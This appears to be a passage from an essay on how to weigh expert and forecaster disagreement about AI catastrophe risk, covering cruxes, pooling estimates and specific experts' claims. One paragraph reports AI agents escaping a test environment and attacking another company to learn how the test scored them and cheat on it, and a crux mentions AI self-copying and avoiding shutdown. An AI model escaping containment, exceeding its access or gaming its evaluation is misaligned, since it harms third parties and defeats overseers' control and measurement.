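Newcomers are easier to persuade than experts. At the Harvard event, 9 of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers also became more confident, although a talk of about an hour by one side's advocate, even with a moderator asking questions, gave them little reason to.

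The gap between 20% and 0.12% exaggerates how far apart specialists are in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Averaging the two estimates is not a neutral solution, because the result depends on the method. The simple average is about 10%. Another method, which Adamczewski discusses, converts each probability to odds (0.25 and 0.0012), takes their geometric mean (0.0173), and converts that back to a probability of 1.7%. This method gives very small estimates much more influence, which makes sense only if we trust them.

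### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for short-term cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but a demonstration of these abilities would worry them. The worried group would be reassured if AI progressed for years without one.

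Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They give examples of how a useful crux might affect someone on each side:

| | Estimate now | Chance of the surprising result | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
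| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

The worried participant could change her estimate a lot, but expects not to. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to her current estimate of 25%, as they must if she is consistent.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the worried group were about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For the sceptics, they were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Answers to many commonly discussed questions, including how AI will affect the economy in the next few years, would do little to change either group's views. Participants did expect to be influenced by whether people they respected had changed their minds.

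In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania) says investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and cheat on it. The attack is closer to the real demonstration sceptics demand than anything available in 2023. But cheating on a test falls far short of avoiding shutdown or trying to seize power, and LEAP's latest estimates of catastrophe predate the attack.

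Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that at least one of a broader set of disasters would happen within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

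### Accuracy so far does not settle it

Past forecasting accuracy gives little reason to believe one group over the other. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risk. If the most accurate participants had consistently given low estimates, that would have been some reason to believe those estimates, but all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

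The test was weak because only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the expert groups were so similar in accuracy that a modest relationship would have been hard to detect. Skill at forecasting the next three years may also have little to do with skill at forecasting the rest of the century.

Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower chances of extinction from every source. This supports the lower estimates only if the same skill identifies good long-range forecasters, which the institute is still testing.

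More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. But even if one group's forecasts were clearly more accurate, that would not settle whether to trust its estimates for 2100.

### Four questions inside one

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a hybrid question, and Rosenberg and colleagues found four main disagreements within it. Each calls for different expertise:

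| Part | What people disagree about | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | When AI will far surpass people at everything that matters | AI researchers and people who test AI systems |
| Control | How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction | Alignment and computer security researchers |
| Human response | Whether governments and companies will act in time | Political scientists, economists and lawyers |
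| Vulnerability | How hard it would be, even for an advanced AI, to kill everyone | Specialists in epidemics, weapons, food supply and infrastructure |

Small disagreements about each part can produce a much larger one about the whole. Suppose catastrophe requires all four parts to go badly. Someone who gives each part a 67% chance of going badly, assuming the earlier ones have, gets a total of 0.67⁴, or about 20%. Someone who gives each a 19% chance gets 0.13%. Neither 67% nor 19% sounds extreme, but the totals are close to the two groups' medians.

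This is a simplification, because a catastrophe might not fit the four parts. For example, a person could use an obedient AI to make a weapon, without any failure of control. Multiplying the parts also compounds any bias in them.

Nobody is an expert on all four parts of the question. An AI researcher may know what next year's model will be able to do, but has no special knowledge of how Congress would react or how many people could survive a pandemic. A political scientist may know how slowly governments usually act, but not whether they will have ten years' warning or ten days'. Even specialists in AI control have studied only systems much weaker than the ones the question is about.

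There is some early evidence on how humans might respond. The median LEAP expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release, because the models were already out, but it suggests that governments can act quickly. In their written reasons, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt safety rules before anything killed 10% of humanity, and optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave less time for such a response.

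### Engineers or forecasters?

People who trust the specialists can point out that those who work on these systems see them before anyone else, including failures that never become public. AI experts also underestimated recent progress less than superforecasters did. A forecast based on how often past technologies have destroyed humanity will always be low, because none has, and it would be the same just before the first one that did. Some insiders have also made personal sacrifices to give their warnings, as Coxon did when he resigned.

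AI specialists know about capability and part of control, but much less about human response and vulnerability. Sarma and colleagues add that AI experts have no track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI. Hubinger, Irving and Williams have all worked at leading AI companies, yet their estimates differ widely, even after allowing for the different dates and conditions of those estimates.

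Insiders are also a selected group. SMARTmania describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Palisade admits that it found them through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. People who think the risk is tiny have less reason to take a job reducing it. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

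The case for trusting superforecasters is that they have shown, on hundreds of questions, that they can keep a vivid story from distorting their estimates. The specialists in the Delphi study have no such record. Saeri and colleagues list this as a limitation, and note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In the 2022 tournament, experts did this for nuclear war as well as AI, as one would expect if specialists tend to overrate the dangers they study. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent more than twice as many hours on it as the worried group and still did not find the arguments convincing.

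However, this record covers fairly uncertain events in the near future, not the choice between a 0.1% and a 3% risk by 2100. Superforecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would change, and one of the sceptics' main stated reasons for their low estimates was the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

Not all good forecasters agree with the superforecasters. The same commenters who discussed the tournament noted that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the forecasting website Metaculus, which had both done very well in another competition, put the risk of AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster did. These are only two examples, and the person who chose them was himself more worried than most.

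### Using no number at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both groups' numbers. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that such estimates have no reliable basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Human extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how good anyone's judgement is on events this rare.

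They also argue that a government that wants to restrict what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that expressing a forecaster's hunch as a percentage does not make it such a reason.

The estimates give this position a lot of support. They can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on who answers, and the public's estimates can differ by far more depending on the format of the question. In the Delphi paper, Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages only summarise beliefs, then say that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be "intolerable" under many frameworks for managing risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this sort of step from opinion to policy.

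The best reply is that a government cannot avoid judging how likely the danger is. If it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were too small to matter, which is also a hunch. NASA had to make the same kind of judgement before every Shuttle launch.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that many useful policies don't depend on the probability of catastrophe. Better security at AI companies and independent testing would make sense whether it was 0.12% or 20%. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration agreed. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

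That works for precautions with small downsides but not for those with large ones. Suppose a long pause in AI development would halve the risk of extinction but cause 20 million deaths by delaying new medicines. With eight billion people alive, halving the risk would save 800 million lives on average if the risk is 20%, but only about five million if it is 0.12%. The pause is therefore worth it under the first estimate but not the second, and a government that trusts neither still has to decide whether to pause.

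## How to weigh a specialist's claim about advanced AI

Most people who hear a specialist's claim about AI cannot check it, and another specialist will usually contradict it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, other people's appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five can still help with claims about AI, though they are harder to use there than in medicine or car repair.

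### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some sign of who knows more. He trusts quick, smooth answers much less, because coaching can produce them. A long written exchange about AI is therefore more useful to her than a television debate.

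Some arguments about AI also rest on evidence that only company staff can see. They use new models months before anyone else, so an engineer who says she has seen what is coming may well be right. But she has seen only the next model or two, and she can infer little from them about AI in the year 2100.

Agreement among experts is worth less than it looks if they got their views from each other. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Counting the followers adds nothing, even if the guru is usually right. In terms of odds, the effect of hearing two experts endorse a claim is

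new odds = old odds × (chance A endorses it if true ÷ chance if false) × (chance B agrees with A if true ÷ chance if false)

Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 50% chance of being true, and expert A is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Her endorsement raises the probability to 67%. If a second expert, B, is equally reliable and worked the answer out separately, his agreement raises it to 80%. If B agrees with A 90% of the time when she is right and 75% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement raises it only to 71%. If he is as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, it stays at 67%, and Goldman points out that this is true even if he follows her only 40% of the time.

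*Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes a one-sentence 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of them had probably read the same few arguments, so their signatures count for far less than hundreds of separate opinions. They still count for more than one opinion, because some signatories worked on different systems at rival companies. The same discount applies to sceptics who repeat each other's rebuttals.

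Signs of expertise, such as degrees, prizes and colleagues' opinions, are most reliable when a profession has tested its members on the question at hand. Universities examine people in machine learning, but nobody awards a qualification in predicting how AI will affect the world. A prize for work on neural networks is good evidence that the winner understands neural networks, but weaker evidence that they can predict AI's wider effects.

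To illustrate how interests can bias research, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a reader learns little from a favourable company-sponsored study but a lot from an unfavourable one.

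AI company leaders and many of their staff own shares, and a claim that AI will soon do most office work helps sell both shares and software. The financial incentive is less clear for a claim that AI might kill everyone, which makes the product sound powerful but also invites regulation. Critics have interests too, such as selling books or defending their professions. Goldman worries most about a bias shared by a whole field, such as a tendency to exaggerate results to win funding, because the experts who could expose the bias also have it.

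Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city can look up and see. A layperson can therefore identify an expert by checking old predictions that she couldn't have evaluated when they were made. The same test can work for private knowledge of AI. If an engineer keeps predicting correctly what the public will be able to do with AI a year later, outsiders have reason to believe that she knows something they don't. A prediction of human extinction can't be confirmed this way, since nobody would be left to check, so a specialist's record has to come from other predictions.

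### Five steps

Goldman's list can be turned into a procedure for a single claim:

1. Split the claim into parts that need different evidence.
2. Match each part to a field, and give the speaker an expert's credit only for the parts in his own.
3. Look for a scored record on similar questions, either his or that of people like him.
4. Discount agreement that comes from shared sources.
5. Widen the range to allow for what his argument leaves out.

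A speaker's interests matter most when step 3 finds nothing, because then the listener has only his word.

Following the steps also takes some knowledge of AI. Someone who has never heard of a particular benchmark may not notice that three forecasters all relied on it. The steps can prevent some bad mistakes, but two careful people can follow them and still disagree.

### Jack Clark on automated AI research

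In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that there was at least a 60% chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor without help. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he also put the chance at 30% by 2027.

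Clark's claim has at least two parts. One is that AI will keep getting better at the tasks that make up AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. The other is that these tasks are the whole job, including deciding which experiments are worth running and thinking of new approaches when the old ones stop working. According to The Decoder, his case rests mainly on benchmark trends, including one for SWE-Bench, a test of practical programming. These trends are good evidence that AI is improving at the tasks, but much weaker evidence that the job requires nothing else.

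Both parts belong to AI research, and Clark is well placed to see how researchers at a leading company use AI. However, he says he based his view on "publicly available information". Outsiders can therefore check his argument, which counts in its favour, but his position inside Anthropic adds less to it than readers may assume.

Clark has no scored record on this question, and neither does anyone else. By Todd's count, advances that company leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If that pattern held over longer periods, something Clark expected within 32 months could take up to eight years, until 2034. But Clark gave a probability rather than a promise, and forecasters have generally underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise. These records point in opposite directions, so they don't justify a large correction to his forecast either way.

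Other people who expect automated research soon often cite the same benchmarks, so their agreement adds little evidence. Anthropic would also benefit if investors believed Clark, although he calls his view reluctant.

The largest adjustment comes from allowing for the possibility that an AI can do the tasks in a job but not the whole job. A reader might accept Clark's 60% if benchmark trends are a good guide to the whole job, but say 10% if they are not. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her own estimate would be 35%. Clark may have already allowed for this gap, so she should check his essay before lowering his figure, to avoid making the same correction twice.

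The forecast may never prove clearly right or wrong. If, in January 2029, a company has a system that trains a better one while engineers stand by to fix problems, Clark could say that the system "could plausibly" have done it alone, and a critic could say that it didn't.

### Geoffrey Hinton on jobs

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in December 2025 that in the following year AI would have "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs", according to SlashGear's *'Godfather Of AI' Has A Grim Prediction For Jobs In 2026*. He reasoned that the length of task AI can do doubles about every seven months. It had gone from a minute's worth of coding to projects of about an hour, he said, and in a few years it would reach projects that take months. Very few people would then be needed for software engineering, he predicted.

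Hinton's claim about task length is within his field, and the arithmetic roughly works. A working month is about 170 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones takes a little over seven doublings, or just over four years at his rate. It is uncertain whether the rate will hold, but METR and others measure it, and Hinton is as qualified as anyone to say what neural networks might learn next.

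The claim about jobs is mostly an economic one. If AI lets one programmer do the work of four, companies will need a quarter as many programmers to write the same amount of software. But software would become cheaper, and if customers then bought four times as much of it, companies would need as many programmers as before. Hinton can't work out from his knowledge of neural networks how much more software customers would buy.

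Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of mass unemployment* describes a conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders in which Hinton gave an economic reason to expect massive unemployment. Technology companies are investing roughly a trillion dollars in data centres and chips, and he thinks one of the main ways to earn it back is to sell AI that does people's work more cheaply. The investment is evidence of what investors hope will happen, but they could be wrong and lose their money.

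Hinton's track record on almost the same question consists of one forecast. In 2016 he was broadly right that AI would learn to read medical images and wrong that this would make it pointless to train radiologists. His mistake was in inferring how many people employers would need from what AI could do, and he makes the same kind of inference here.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, as writing in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". McCrory was writing about his own field. Anthropic might prefer the public to be calm about jobs, but he wasn't just repeating the company's line, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of heavy losses in office work. McCrory's finding doesn't refute Hinton, though. AI could have had little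 effect on employment by mid-2026 and still cause mass unemployment in 2035. Hinton's forecast for 2026 was also about what AI would be able to do, which employment figures can't test.

A reader who wants a second opinion on Hinton's claim might turn to Sanders's October 2025 report, which projected that automation could eliminate close to 100 million American jobs. According to Mint, the report drew partly on estimates from ChatGPT. A chatbot trained on years of articles about AI and unemployment, including interviews with Hinton, is a poor source of independent support for his claim.

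Hinton compared forecasting AI to driving in fog. He told Sanders that the next year or two are fairly visible, but that nobody knows what the world will look like in ten years. A listener who accepts this should rely on his predictions about what AI will be able to do next year, and treat mass unemployment as a possibility that economists need to study.

### Sergiu Klainerman on extinction

Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, published his essay in October 2026. He calls fears of human extinction "widely exaggerated" but gives no probability, and he considers it irresponsible to predict that human-level AI will soon kill everyone.

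Klainerman mainly argues that the extinction scenario depends on AI that keeps improving itself without human help, and that nobody has shown how this could happen. Some systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, has found better algorithms for training the language model it runs on, but people chose its goals and how to measure its success. Klainerman doubts that a system built to optimise within a framework will come up with a new one, as physicists did when they moved from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

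AI's ability in mathematics falls within Klainerman's field, and some test results bear on it. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved in 12 pages or fewer. Thirty expert reviewers graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. The best system solved nine, two more than in the previous round, and at least one system solved each problem. The explanations were often poor. These results fit Klainerman's view that AI is getting very good at finding proofs but is worse at making them illuminating. They don't test his view that AI will not invent important new concepts, because people had chosen the problems.

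Equally qualified mathematicians disagree with Klainerman about that. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Both men have an interest in the survival of their profession, but only Tsimerman's conclusion goes against that interest, which is a small reason to give his view more weight.

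Whether AI can improve itself indefinitely is a question for AI researchers. Klainerman supports his doubts with an analogy from biology. Scientists have tried for 70 years to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals, which he considers a more modest goal, and they are still far from it. But failure at one hard problem is weak evidence about a different one, just as being unable to build a bird didn't stop engineers from building aeroplanes. His more direct point, that existing systems improve only within limits people set, is stronger. Clark's benchmarks also leave open whether AI can improve beyond those limits. Clark expects that it soon will and Klainerman doesn't, but neither has evidence from an attempt that clearly succeeded or failed.

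Extinction might also happen without self-improving AI, and Klainerman himself says misuse of AI and failures of control deserve attention now. Suppose a reader puts the total risk at 5%, with four percentage points from self-improving AI and one from everything else. If his essay persuades her to halve the first figure, her total should fall to 3% rather than close to zero, because he has given her no reason to change the rest.

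### Pooling 3% and 0.38%

After weighing the speakers, a reader may want to combine their numbers. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of about 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The plain average is

(3% + 0.38%) ÷ 2 = 1.69%

The other common method uses odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p:

- AI experts: 0.03 ÷ 0.97 = 0.0309
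- Superforecasters: 0.0038 ÷ 0.9962 = 0.00381
- Geometric mean: √(0.0309 × 0.00381) = 0.0109
- As a probability: 0.0109 ÷ 1.0109 = 1.07%

The plain average makes sense to someone who thinks one group is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean is the midpoint in ratios, so the experts' odds are 2.85 times the pooled odds, which are 2.85 times the superforecasters' odds.

A reader who trusts one group more can count its estimate twice:

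| Weights | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| AI experts count double | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Superforecasters count double | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The six answers range from about one in 130 to one in 47. Switching between the two methods changes the result by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and moving the double weight from one group to the other changes it by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Both effects are much smaller than the original disagreement, a factor of eight.

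Equal weights are easier to defend than weights based on past accuracy. AI experts did better on the 2022 questions about AI, and counting those questions as a single surprise favours them by about 2.5 to 1. Using that ratio as the weight gives a plain average of 2.3%. But the questions were about test scores, and accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no relationship with estimates of long-term risk.

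Weighting the two groups' estimates differently cannot correct a mistake that both groups share. Anyone who publishes the pooled figure should therefore print both estimates beside it and say that the true risk could be outside the range between them.

### What AI forecasters add

By 2026, people could also ask an AI system for a forecast. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that an AI system had for the first time ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it says the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

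In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a head-to-head contest reported in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots in the 2026 contest did worse than the top ten, losing by 12 points.

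Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much the ForecastBench result means. One market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. Good Judgment says its own clients ask about new kinds of event with little data. It also objects that systems that can see a market's price may just be copying it. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but readers can judge the climate example themselves.

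Decisions about AI often need a conditional forecast, such as the chance of catastrophe if governments pause development. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

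Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. What governments want to know is whether a pause would cause the risk to fall, and a pause is most likely when things already look dangerous. Here is an invented case in which a pause always halves the risk:

| Situation | How likely | Chance of a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
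| Alarming | 20% | 60% | 10% | 5% |

A perfect forecaster would put the risk at 3.2% if there is a pause and 1.9% if there isn't, because most pauses happen in the alarming situation. A minister who read only those two numbers would conclude that pausing raises the risk. Alexander reports that the institute is testing whether AI can separate cause from coincidence. It has the AI forecast a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay with one thing changed. Nobody has yet shown that AI can separate the two for real events.

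Like human forecasters, AI forecasters tend to underestimate AI. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Nobody has scored an AI system on forecasts for 2050 or 2100, because the systems are too new. AI systems are most useful at step 3, for the parts of a claim that can be checked soon. Someone weighing Clark's forecast could ask several systems how far programming scores will rise in six months, and later check which came closest. If asked for the chance of extinction, the systems would produce an estimate with no track record to support it.

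### 241 models and one answer

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question about extinction or disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in a 2023 survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

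Kauk says the language models' 241 answers, nearly all close to 10%, are not independent judgements. The models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and companies adjust their answers in similar ways. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources, and more may have drawn on them without mentioning it.

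The earlier formula for the error of an average shows how quickly shared errors use up a large sample. If the errors of n estimates have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, 241 models are worth about ten. With 0.5, they are worth two. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because nobody knows the right answer, but the narrow spread gives no reason to think it is low.

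Some of the results are harder to explain as simple copying. The typical estimate rose with a model's price, which usually tracks capability, from 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether capable models have some information about their own abilities, and says that his data do not show it. Expensive models may also just retain more of what people have written about the danger. Researchers could test this by training a model without any published estimates and checking whether it still gives 10%.

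Until someone does, a reader who already knows the human surveys should barely change her mind because of the 241 answers.

### What researchers can do when they speak in public

Experts can make their claims easier for listeners to weigh by saying when they have left their field, as they already should under Gerken's guideline. An AI researcher could do this partway through an answer, when she moves from what a system can do to what employers or governments will do about it.

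A specialist could give a range and a date instead of saying "soon", and define the event clearly enough that a stranger could later tell whether it had happened. If she relies on something she has seen inside a company, she should say so, even if she can't describe it, and say whether she owns shares in the company.

If asked about programmers' jobs, she might answer, "I think there's an 80% chance that AI will first complete a typical month-long software project on its own between 2028 and 2034. If it still can't manage a week-long project by the end of 2028, I'll move those dates back. How many programmers will lose their jobs depends on how much more software people buy, and that's a question for an economist." A producer might prefer a guest who predicts mass unemployment, because that is more quotable. But an economist can use her forecast, and anyone can check at the end of 2028 whether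 she revised it as promised.

Some forecasters explain in public why they changed their minds. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then, but that AI is now close to the best humans and that its success with open problems in mathematics removed one of his main doubts. He also discloses that he has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, which lets readers decide whether to discount his new opinion.
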